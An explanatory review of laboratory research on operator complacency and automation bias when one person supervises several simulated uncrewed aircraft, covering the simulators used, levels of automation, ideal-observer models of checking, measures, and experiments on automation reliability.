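# Complacency in Laboratory Studies of One Operator Supervising Several Uncrewed Aircraft

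## One operator, several aircraft: the task and the simulators

People on the ground operate uncrewed aircraft, and most military types need more than one operator. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues gave the examples of the Predator and the Shadow, two American military aircraft that each needed a crew of two. The US military wanted one person to look after several aircraft instead, while automation did most of the work. Since about 2000, laboratories in the United States and elsewhere have tested this arrangement with simulated aircraft. Many of their experiments bear on complacency, which means checking automation less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed.

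In this literature, UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) usually means the aircraft alone, while UAS (unmanned aerial system) also includes the ground station and the people. Some papers use RPA, for remotely piloted aircraft.

### What the operator does

The operator's role is supervisory control: overseeing automation that flies the aircraft, and stepping in only occasionally to set goals, approve plans or correct faults. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the role into five parts: planning a course of action, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening if something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. In a laboratory mission, the targets and routes may be loaded before the participant starts, so monitoring and intervening when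 events disrupt the plan can take up most of the session.

When a new target appears, the operator chooses which aircraft will take it or accepts the computer's choice. The operator then checks the aircraft's new route against threat areas and deadlines before approving it. Once the aircraft reaches the target, its camera sends back a picture, and the operator decides what it shows, such as how many objects of a certain kind there are or whether a vehicle is friendly or hostile. Meanwhile, a panel of indicators shows the state of each aircraft's systems, and the operator has to spot any warning and respond to it.

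Simulators usually add smaller duties, such as answering text messages from a commander, to keep the operator realistically busy. Experimenters can also send questions through the chat window and use the answers to judge how much attention the operator has to spare and how well they understand the situation.

### Why automation has to do the flying

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe the control of an uncrewed aircraft as a set of nested loops. A control loop is a cycle of observing a state, comparing it with the desired state, and acting on the difference. The innermost loop is guidance and motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop is navigation, which involves following waypoints, reaching targets on time, and avoiding threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and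 payload management, in which the operator reads the sensors and decides how to respond. Another loop, system health and status monitoring, runs throughout the flight.

When an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. An aircraft that has lost stable flight cannot keep to a route, and an aircraft off its route cannot photograph the right target. The operator must therefore attend to the inner loop first, and flying by hand takes much of the attention that navigation and the payload also need. Two people can divide this work when they have a single aircraft. One person flying four by hand would have four inner loops that all needed immediate attention, and almost no attention left for the decisions that need a person. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that automation must run the innermost loop entirely before one operator can supervise several aircraft.

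Getting priorities wrong is dangerous even with one aircraft, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to it. For several aircraft, they propose that the operator work directly with a single mission and payload manager shared by all the vehicles, while automation handles routine navigation and motion control. Their diagram of the control loops shows health monitoring with a dashed line because the operator attends to it only intermittently, giving it much lower priority when busy with something else.

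Complacency can therefore arise in more than one place. In the health loop, the operator may miss a fault in an aircraft's systems. In navigation and mission management, the operator may accept a bad route that the computer proposes or a wrong label that it gives a picture.

### Levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task the automation does by itself, from offering information to acting alone. The usual scale has ten steps and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles.

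| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few |
| 4 | Puts forward one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option once the person approves (management by consent) |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
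| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no reference to the person |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for uncrewed aircraft. Under management by consent (level 5), the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. The two can look much the same on a screen, but when the operator's attention is elsewhere, the work waits under consent and goes ahead under exception. Consent also takes more effort, since the operator must respond to every action, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that several aircraft could generate more requests than the operator can handle.

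A single number for a system's level of automation can hide differences between its tasks. An aircraft may fly itself entirely while its operator approves each route and examines each picture without help. Cummings and Mitchell criticised earlier studies for assigning one level to the whole system, or for not separating navigation from mission management, because this made it hard to tell which loop's automation had produced an effect. In their own experiment they fully automated the inner loop, held navigation support at an intermediate level, and varied only the help with mission and payload. Chen and colleagues describe another way to divide automation, by stages of human information processing. Automation can help a person acquire information, analyse it, select an action or carry it out, and a system may do a lot at one stage and little at the next.

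### The simulators

The Humans and Automation Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built MAUVE, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment. The participant supervises four aircraft on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. One screen shows a map, and the other shows the status of each aircraft, a chat window and the schedule. The aircraft start with targets and routes, and the participant re-plans when new threats, new targets or system failures disrupt the schedule. Each target has a time window, and a participant who expects to miss it can request a delay. The simulator almost always grants requests made 15 minutes ahead and never grants those made at the last moment. The simulation runs about four times faster than real time, so a strike lasting hours fits into 30 minutes.

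Experimenters can vary the number of surprises in a MAUVE session (seven or thirteen in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment) and the help that the participant gets with the schedule. There are four versions of this help:

- "manual", a table of text with times and the next expected action;
- "passive", which turns the same information into a colour-coded timeline;
- "active", which also highlights periods when several aircraft will need attention at once, and recommends a change to relieve them;
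- "super-active", which has the timeline but no recommendations, and in which the computer arms and fires the weapons itself. A box appears up to 30 seconds before each action so that the participant can veto it.

Cummings and Mitchell match these roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. They put the passive timeline at level 2, although it makes the schedule easier to read and lists no options. When they compare their work with earlier Air Force studies, they treat the active version as closest to management by consent, which is level 5. What the screen offers and what happens if the operator does not respond are a better basis for comparing laboratories than the level number.

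MIT's other simulator, RESCHU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles), combines air, water and land vehicles. The participant directs them on surveillance missions and inspects the pictures they return. In the version described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the participant judges whether a contact is a friend or a foe, and can then assign an underwater vehicle to attack a foe. Experimenters can change the mix of vehicles, whose roles include providing sensor coverage and collecting images.

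The Air Force Research Laboratory, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, has used two main simulators for this work. The earlier one is MIIIRO, the Multi-modal Immersive and Intelligent Interface for Remote Operation. The participant sits at two monitors with a keyboard and a mouse, and can do a task by hand or leave it to the automation. In the laboratory's multi-aircraft experiments from that period, participants supervised up to four aircraft, and the experimenters varied the level of automation and the quality of the computer's advice.

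ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy) came next. OR Concepts Applied developed it, and *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) sets out several levels of automation for each of four tasks: allocating targets, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe how their laboratory used it. New imaging tasks arrive during the mission, and the participant assigns them to aircraft and then re-routes the aircraft to match. At a low level of automation the participant makes many selections by hand, while at a high level the computer does many of the steps. In one version the participant has to inspect the proposed route on the map and decide whether it is appropriate, whereas in earlier versions the participant only had to check its parameters.

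ALOA is unusually adjustable. Experimenters can set the level of automation separately for each task, for example making allocation highly automatic but not routing, and can choose how often the computer is right. The level can also change during a session, when the participant's performance crosses a threshold or the participant selects a new level. For image analysis, the available levels include both management by consent and management by exception. Ruff and Calhoun report sessions with one aircraft and with three.

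Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and their colleagues at the University of Illinois used fewer aircraft, one or two, and left more of the navigation to the participant. The participant guides each aircraft through the legs of a mission, searches the camera picture for targets, and watches gauges for system failures. The experimenters can add an autopilot, an aid that recognises targets, or a sound that signals a fault, and can make the automation imperfectly reliable.

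In the Naval Research Laboratory's SCOUT (Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed), participants have supervised three uncrewed helicopters. The participant decides which helicopter should look for which target, answers messages, updates the aircraft's settings, and monitors the sensor feeds and the airspace. Experimenters can vary the number of messages and new targets, the complexity of the sensor task, and the reliability of the automation that helps with it.

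Researchers still run studies of this general kind. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation of remotely piloted aircraft to examine the burden of coordinating them between several operators.

### A minute of ALOA

One version of ALOA lasts two hours and has four aircraft. Tasks arrive at about two a minute on average, so a minute with three is fairly busy.

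At the start of such a minute, four aircraft symbols are moving along their routes on the map. In this version, the automation has allocated the targets and planned the routes without the participant. After about ten seconds, one aircraft passes a target and a new line appears in the queue for image analysis. The participant clicks on the line, and a picture opens showing some two dozen green diamonds, squares, circles and triangles. The task is to count the diamonds. Below the picture are the numbers one to eight, and the automation has already highlighted the number five.

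The participant has 30 seconds from when the line appears. Confirming the five takes one click, while counting takes longer. This time the participant counts, finds six diamonds and clicks on six.

Halfway through the minute, a line appears in the queue for weapon release, with a 20-second limit. It opens a photograph of terrain with five tanks on it. Friendly and enemy tanks look very alike, differing slightly in their dimensions and the length of their gun barrels. The automation has drawn red boxes around two tanks that it classifies as enemy, and it recommends "Authorize". Before confirming, the participant should check that both boxes surround enemy tanks and that no enemy tank lacks a box. This is management by consent, so if the participant does nothing before the time runs out, the strike is not authorised.

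While the participant is still comparing gun barrels, a red symbol for an unidentified aircraft appears on the map. The participant has ten seconds to click on it, but the instructions give the photograph priority. The participant finishes with the tanks, clicks on the symbol just in time, and then has nothing to do except watch the map.

At other times, participants have other tasks. When a status light turns yellow or red, they must click it within 15 seconds. A voice reads out call signs, and when participants hear their own, they type in the colour and number that go with it. They also answer questions in the chat window, which are mixed in with messages that need no answer. In many minutes, they have only one task or none.

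The experimenters decide beforehand which of the automation's recommendations will be wrong. For each picture, they can then tell from the computer's log whether the participant confirmed a correct recommendation, confirmed a wrong one, overruled the automation, or never opened the picture.

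## What complacency means and how experiments measure it

When a participant in ALOA confirms that a picture contains five diamonds and it contains six, the computer logs a wrong acceptance but not the reason for it. The participant may have clicked without counting, miscounted, run short of time, or decided that checking one picture was not worth the effort, and only some of these are complacency.

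### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking the automation too little, whereas automation bias is following an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Researchers usually use the term complacency when someone monitors a system that runs by itself, and automation bias when someone uses a decision aid. Either can lead to an error of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the automation gave no warning. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation.

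*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on how prone people are to complacency, lists three elements that definitions generally share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs badly as a result. The article notes that researchers often measure complacency as a missed error or an unacceptably slow response. These measures capture the bad performance but not how often the person checked the system.

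The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that both come largely from the way people divide their attention. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator has several tasks, and those done by hand compete with the automated one for attention.
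2. The operator shifts attention towards the manual tasks. How far it shifts depends on the automation (its reliability and level), on the person (attitudes to technology, tiredness, motivation) and on the other work.
3. As long as the automation works, checking less has no bad consequences, so the operator goes on doing it and may check even less.
4. When the automation fails, the operator lacks the information that would expose the failure, and makes an error of omission or commission. Noticing the failure lowers the operator's trust and brings some attention back.

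A complacent operator using a decision aid takes attention away from the evidence behind its recommendation. In ALOA, that would mean reading the highlighted number without counting the diamonds. The operator may also look at the evidence but not take it in.

Complacency in this sense need not involve laziness or a careless character, and researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices. People install automation so that they can attend to something else, so designers intend operators to withdraw some attention from the automated task. A researcher therefore has to specify how much withdrawal counts as complacency.

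### Other reasons for missing a failure

Overload is the hardest alternative to separate from complacency, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency specifically when several tasks compete. The two differ in whether the operator could have checked the automation's recommendation. Suppose two ALOA pictures arrive together, each with a 30-second limit, and counting the diamonds takes 20 seconds a picture, so nobody can count both in time. An operator who accepts one of the recommendations unchecked is overloaded, whatever their attitude to the automation. If the operator had time to check but left it unused or spent it on something less important, complacency becomes a plausible explanation.

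An operator may also miss a failure because they do not understand the system. Someone who does not know that a fuel reading should fall steadily may look at a frozen one and see nothing wrong. Experimenters can guard against this by testing participants' knowledge before the session and telling them that the automation sometimes fails.

Warning people that automation can fail may still have less effect than letting them experience failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the rest only heard that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses made people less complacent about the alarms and reduced errors of omission, but it did not change how they treated the diagnoses or reduce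 errors of commission. An operator can evidently be careful with one function of a system and complacent about another, so experimenters need to measure checking separately for each.

Finally, an operator may have good reasons not to check. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers working with an automated system under normal conditions. Those who understood the automation better and had more faith in it were more content to leave it unmonitored and intervened less. They may have made an informed decision to leave a dependable system alone. They may also have been overconfident, since they had more faith in the system as well as a better understanding of it. The difference in behaviour does not show which signallers had judged the system correctly.

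### The ideal observer

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to treating missed failures as proof of complacency. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, and will miss some failures even with a perfect division of attention. A miss therefore shows complacency only if the operator was checking less often than an ideal observer would. Moray and Inagaki called the ideal rate of checking "eutactic", and described operators who check more often than that as sceptical.

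They also objected that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation. The real fault may be poor system design.

Suppose a warning stays on the screen for 15 seconds, and the operator's other duties would allow even an ideal observer only one look every 30 seconds. If warnings start at random moments, half of them will appear and disappear between looks, so the ideal observer's failure-detection rate is 50%. An operator with the same rate has done nothing wrong. Keeping the warning on the screen for 30 seconds would let the same operator see every one.

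The ideal rate of looking depends on its purpose. To follow a reading that rises and falls, an operator must look more than twice during each of the reading's fastest cycles, according to the sampling theorem from signal theory. If the fastest cycle takes 20 seconds, the operator needs to look about every 10 seconds. For rare failures, the ideal rate also depends on how much harm a missed failure would do and how much time looking takes from other tasks.

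In a hypothetical task, an aid's recommendations are wrong with probability 0.05. The operator loses 10 points for each missed error and 1 point for each check. For now, we assume that a check always finds any error and that the operator loses no points for correcting it.

- Expected cost of not checking: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per recommendation.
- Cost of checking: 1 point per recommendation.

Over 100 recommendations, an operator who never checks can expect to miss five errors and lose 50 points, while one who checks every time loses 100. Not checking is the better policy, but it gives a failure-detection rate of zero, so a researcher who looked only at missed errors would call the operator who follows it complacent.

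In general, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error multiplied by the penalty for missing it exceeds the penalty for checking. With the other figures unchanged, checking becomes worthwhile if the probability of an error rises above 0.10, if the penalty for a missed error exceeds 20 points, or if the penalty for a check falls below half a point. The penalty for a missed error can matter far more than the automation's reliability. If wrongly approving a strike on a friendly tank lost the operator 1,000 points, a one-point check would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeded one in a thousand.

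The operator may also be able to tell which cases are risky. Suppose that 20 of the 100 recommendations concern blurred pictures, and that four of the five errors are among them. An operator who checks only those 20 loses 20 points for checking and 10 for the remaining error. The total of 30 is less than the operator would lose by never checking or always checking. An operator who checked nothing would therefore be complacent, because the blurred pictures were worth checking.

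Real checks are imperfect. A check that catches only 80% of errors saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 points on average, so it is less worthwhile than a perfect one. It may also lead the operator to reject a correct recommendation, which reduces its value further. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a fuller calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both, the prior probability of a failure, and the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones.

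Operators seldom know the error rate at the start and learn it by checking. If the true rate were 10%, the break-even point in the example, an operator would still find no errors in 29 checks nearly 5% of the time. An operator who stops after five good recommendations has therefore learned little about whether stopping is wise. Some early checks are worth making for the information alone, and so are occasional later ones if the reliability might change.

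*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the ideal-observer approach to a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigned a penalty to the way participants divided their attention, using data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred a higher penalty than the model's optimum. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the claim that growing complacency caused their poor monitoring. The model's best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, unlike in the example above, where it depends on the probability of error. An ideal depends on the penalties and tasks that the modeller includes, so researchers have to publish these along with their conclusions.

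### Recording the checks themselves

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked as well as what they missed. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system rather than aircraft. The system ran by itself until a fault set off an alarm. Fourteen participants diagnosed the faults unaided. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault and, in some versions, recommended the repair or carried it out once the participant agreed.

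The simulator hid each relevant reading until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out beforehand what a participant needed to do to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults took two readings, others took three or four, and the hardest took two readings and two interventions in the system. All participants had passed a test of their knowledge, and the researchers had warned those with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check it.

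While the aid was right, participants made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this figure stayed stable over three 40-minute blocks. Over the same period, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly needed. Counting all the readings they opened would have given the false impression that they were growing complacent.

Then the aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 participants followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided participants diagnosed the same fault correctly. The students were therefore well able to diagnose the fault, and the aid caused the difference. Yet 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and only seven had checked too little. Participants who followed the wrong diagnosis spent less time on each reading than those who caught it, who slowed down when the readings disagreed with the aid.

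Manzey and colleagues count all 18 as cases of automation bias because they use the term for failing to look at evidence, looking without taking it in, and discounting it. A narrower definition covers only people who did not look for contrary evidence, which excludes the 11 who made a full check. Manzey and colleagues also define a complete check without weighing the time and effort it takes. Each participant saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment can show how the group divided but not how often any individual would catch an error.

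### The measures

Most experiments with several aircraft use some of the following measures.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Failure-detection rate | Failures that the operator notices in time ÷ all failures |
| Dependence | Recommendations that the operator accepts ÷ all recommendations |
| Response time | Time from the start of a failure, or the arrival of a recommendation, to the operator's response |
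| Eye movements | Share of looking time spent on a display, looks per minute, or time between looks |
| Trust rating | Average of the operator's answers on a questionnaire scale |

The failure-detection rate is the most direct measure of what goes wrong, but it is often based on very few errors. If 5% of 60 recommendations are wrong, an operator sees three errors and can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. An operator who rejects every recommendation also scores 100%, so researchers need the false-rejection rate too, which is the share of correct recommendations that the operator rejects.

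Cases that the operator never reaches make dependence harder to measure. Suppose an operator accepts 45 of 60 recommendations, rejects five and never opens the pictures for the other ten. Dependence is 75% if the researcher divides by all 60 recommendations, but 90% if the researcher counts only the 50 that the operator dealt with. For alerting systems, researchers often distinguish reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong while the system is silent, from compliance, which is responding promptly when it sounds an alert.

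A fast response can be a benefit of automation or a sign of too little checking. In the life-support experiment, participants whose aid could carry out the repair identified faults in 20.9 seconds on average, against about 28 seconds with the other versions. Manzey and colleagues counted this as better performance. They also used the time from the alarm to the first repair order to indicate how much effort participants put into checking, and by that measure the same group put in less effort than the group whose aid only named the fault. Average response times also leave out missed failures, so an operator who notices three failures out of ten, in four seconds each, has a faster average than one who notices all ten in seven seconds each.

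Eye tracking comes closer to measuring operators' checks. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, at high and low workload, and the researchers examined their performance and visual attention. This design lets researchers see whether people look more often at the display that fails more often. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* links different patterns of eye movement to giving up on a supervisory task and to becoming less alert while doing it. Where people look is still only a guide to what they notice, as the 11 students who opened all the right readings show.

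Trust ratings measure an attitude. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively. But high trust may be justified when the automation is nearly always right, and a person who trusts it may still check it because the stakes are high. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) studied performance, trust and visual attention together, and recommended collecting several measures of the operator's state in real time.

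Some researchers compare the operator's decisions with the best that anyone could achieve with the same aid. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* made this comparison for people doing a classification task. The aid improved their performance, but they remained far below the optimum however its advice was presented. They performed better with aids that were 85% or 96% reliable than with one that was 60% reliable, but they came closer to the optimum when the aid was less reliable. Performance and closeness to the optimum are therefore separate results. An operator can fall short of the optimum by making too little use of good advice.

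### Two operators with the same dependence

Suppose an aid makes 60 recommendations, of which 52 are right and eight are wrong. Operator A accepts all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones. Operator B also accepts 52 recommendations, but six of them are wrong, and B rejects six that are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 52 | 46 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 6 |
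| Errors accepted | 0 | 6 |
| Errors rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Dependence | 52 ÷ 60 = 86.7% | 52 ÷ 60 = 86.7% |
| Failure-detection rate | 8 ÷ 8 = 100% | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |
| False-rejection rate | 0 ÷ 52 = 0% | 6 ÷ 52 = 11.5% |
| Right decisions to accept or reject | 60 (100%) | 48 (80%) |

Both operators' dependence equals the aid's reliability, 86.7%. This match doesn't show that both trust the aid as much as it deserves, because B makes only 48 right decisions, while someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would make 52.

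Dependence combines two different acceptance rates:

Dependence = (reliability × share of correct recommendations accepted) + (error rate × share of errors accepted)

Many pairs of acceptance rates give the same total, so researchers have to report the two rates separately. Even then, B's results do not establish complacency, because B may have examined all 60 cases carefully but been unable to tell a friendly tank from an enemy one. In that case, a remedy aimed at complacency, such as a reminder to check, would not help B.

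### What a study must record

Before a result counts as complacency, a study needs to record:

- what the operator checked in each case, through clicks, eye movements or readings opened, and separately for each automated function;
- how much checking the task warranted, given the error rate, the cost of a miss and the cost of a check, and what participants knew about these;
- what the operator did when the automation was right and when it was wrong, as separate figures;
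- whether the operator had the time and knowledge to make the check, for example by comparison with people doing the same task unaided.

A study that records only missed failures or wrongly accepted plans can still reveal a danger, since the consequences may be just as bad whatever the cause. But it measures detection or acceptance, and complacency is one possible explanation for the result. The same conditions apply where researchers have already used the word "complacency", as they did for an MIT finding on automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it.

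## Automation reliability and the detection of its failures

The central prediction in research on complacency is that people check automation less as it becomes more reliable, and therefore detect fewer of its rare failures. An experiment can support one part of this prediction without the other. People may check less and still catch the failures because they are obvious. They may also check as often as before but miss more failures, because unexpected ones are harder to recognise.

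Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation's output is correct, but experimenters count different things as cases. Suppose an aircraft's health monitor takes 1,000 readings, ten of them show a fault, and the monitor's only error is to miss one of the ten. It is 90% reliable if only the faults count as cases, and 99.9% reliable if every reading does. Reliability percentages from different laboratories are therefore not always comparable.

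### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental support for the prediction. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. When the simulation included several tasks, participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer automation failures than those with variable reliability.

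Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) described an early version of this work, with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised four meters with moving pointers. A malfunction shifted the point around which a pointer fluctuated. Normally a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press a key.

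Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability, the automation dealt with 14 of them (87.5%) and left two to the participant. At low reliability, it dealt with nine (56.25%) and left seven. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was detecting more than 80% of the failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved, but its detection rate remained below that of the variable-reliability group.

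Several features of the design make complacency a plausible explanation. Both groups had detected most malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand, so they knew what to look for. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable-reliability group had not caught more failures by neglecting its other work. The constant-reliability group could apparently have checked more with little harm to those tasks. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's later objection that even an ideal observer misses some failures. But the researchers had told all participants to focus on the two manual tasks, so some of the measured inattention was a result of following instructions.

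The result does not support the simplest form of the prediction, because what mattered was whether reliability changed. Within the constant-reliability group, people whose automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from people whose automation missed two. The researchers had expected consistency to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. They were still somewhat surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, however, because it had only 24 participants spread over four patterns of reliability, or about six per pattern.

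*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment, in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

In the 1993 study, participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. The poor detection therefore depended on competing tasks, which people supervising several aircraft often face.

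The automation in these experiments failed two to seven times every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested whether people notice a failure that happens only once. Participants had a simple task, a complex task alone, or a complex task combined with others. In the simple and combined conditions, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. This resembles the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. People with the complex task alone did equally well early and late. The simple task may have been too dull to hold participants' attention, and the combined tasks may have left them too little attention for monitoring.

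### When an aid becomes worse than none

A designer deciding whether to install an imperfect aid needs to know how reliable it must be before people do better with it than without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies of automation that diagnoses a situation for its user, and compared performance with and without the aid at different levels of reliability. When reliability was below about 70%, people generally did worse with the aid than alone.

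Later papers put this crossover slightly higher. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) gives a range of 70–75%, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gives about 75%.

The crossover exists because people keep using bad aids, even though they could in principle avoid any harm by ignoring them. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often rely on such aids to save mental effort for other tasks. An operator supervising several aircraft has many other tasks, and so has more reason than most to rely on a poor aid.

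A hypothetical example shows that the crossover does not measure complacency. An operator working alone classifies 80% of pictures correctly. With an aid, the operator accepts every correct recommendation and corrects every error they notice.

| | Poor aid | Good aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's reliability | 60% | 95% |
| Failure-detection rate | 40% | 10% |
| Errors caught per 100 pictures | 16 | 0.5 |
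| Errors missed per 100 pictures | 24 | 4.5 |
| Right decisions overall | 76% | 95.5% |

The operator catches a much larger share of the poor aid's errors but still does worse than they would alone. With the good aid, the operator misses 90% of its errors but makes far better decisions. A designer who cared only about average performance would choose the good aid. But if one of the 4.5 missed errors could be an attack on a friendly tank, the designer would also want to know whether the operator failed to check that picture despite having time to do so.

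People can also make too little use of an aid whose reliability is above the crossover. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that when the automation is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person always followed the automation. One reason may be that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* connects this to an expectation that automation should be flawless.

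The 70% figure is an average over many tasks and should not serve as a design standard. Someone who is right 95% of the time unaided could do worse by following an aid that is right 80% of the time, and someone who is guessing could do better with an aid that is right only 60% of the time. The figure does help in interpreting experiments. When researchers compare an aid that is 65% reliable with one that is 90% reliable, the less reliable aid may be hardly worth having.

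### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, made this comparison with 193 participants, either students at the University of Western Australia or people from the local community. Each participant completed 120 missions and had 60 seconds in each to choose between two uncrewed air, ground or surface vehicles. The choice depended on journey time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and hazards such as thunderstorms altered the figures.

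A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It gave accurate information in 65% of missions for half the participants and in 90% for the rest. When it was wrong, it had left out a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect. Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the information was accurate, so choosing the right vehicle by luck did not count as a full success. They learned after every mission whether the aid had been right.

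Participants with the more reliable aid made faster and more accurate decisions and trusted the aid more. They were also more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong, as the reliability prediction implies. Participants with the less reliable aid were more likely to reject good advice. Some participants in each group saw extra information about how the aid had reached its scores. With this information, people with the less reliable aid no longer rejected good advice more often than the other group, but people with the more reliable aid still accepted bad advice. This may be because people who have learned that an aid is usually right don't read its explanations.

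Reduced checking of this kind may be sensible. Gegoff and colleagues describe theories in which people adapt by verifying advice less when it has a good record. At 90% reliability, only 12 of the 120 missions contained inaccurate information, compared with 42 at 65%. The recommended vehicle could still be the right one in those missions, so there may have been fewer harmful recommendations than missions with inaccurate information.

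Gegoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of uncrewed vehicles. Raising the automation's reliability from 70% to 90% led participants to accept more correct advice, more wrong advice, and more advice without verifying it. These results support both halves of the prediction in a single task, at reliability levels well below what an operator would expect of a working aircraft.

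Counting the errors that operators accept leaves out the benefits of reliable aids. In *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2014), two-person teams carried out a simulated air-defence task at two levels of task load, with an aid at one of three levels of reliability. Team members communicated through a chat window, where the aid's advice also appeared. Performance fell as task load rose, but it fell less with a reliable aid. The effect of load depended on reliability in every measure of performance. The experiment measured team performance but not how many of the aid's errors the teams caught, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that reliability breeds complacency. It also tested pairs rather than single operators, and one partner may notice what the other misses.

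The clearest evidence against the prediction comes from the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues with three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The detection rate was similar across the three levels. Participants also spread their visual attention fairly evenly over the displays throughout the experiment and did not favour the least reliable one.

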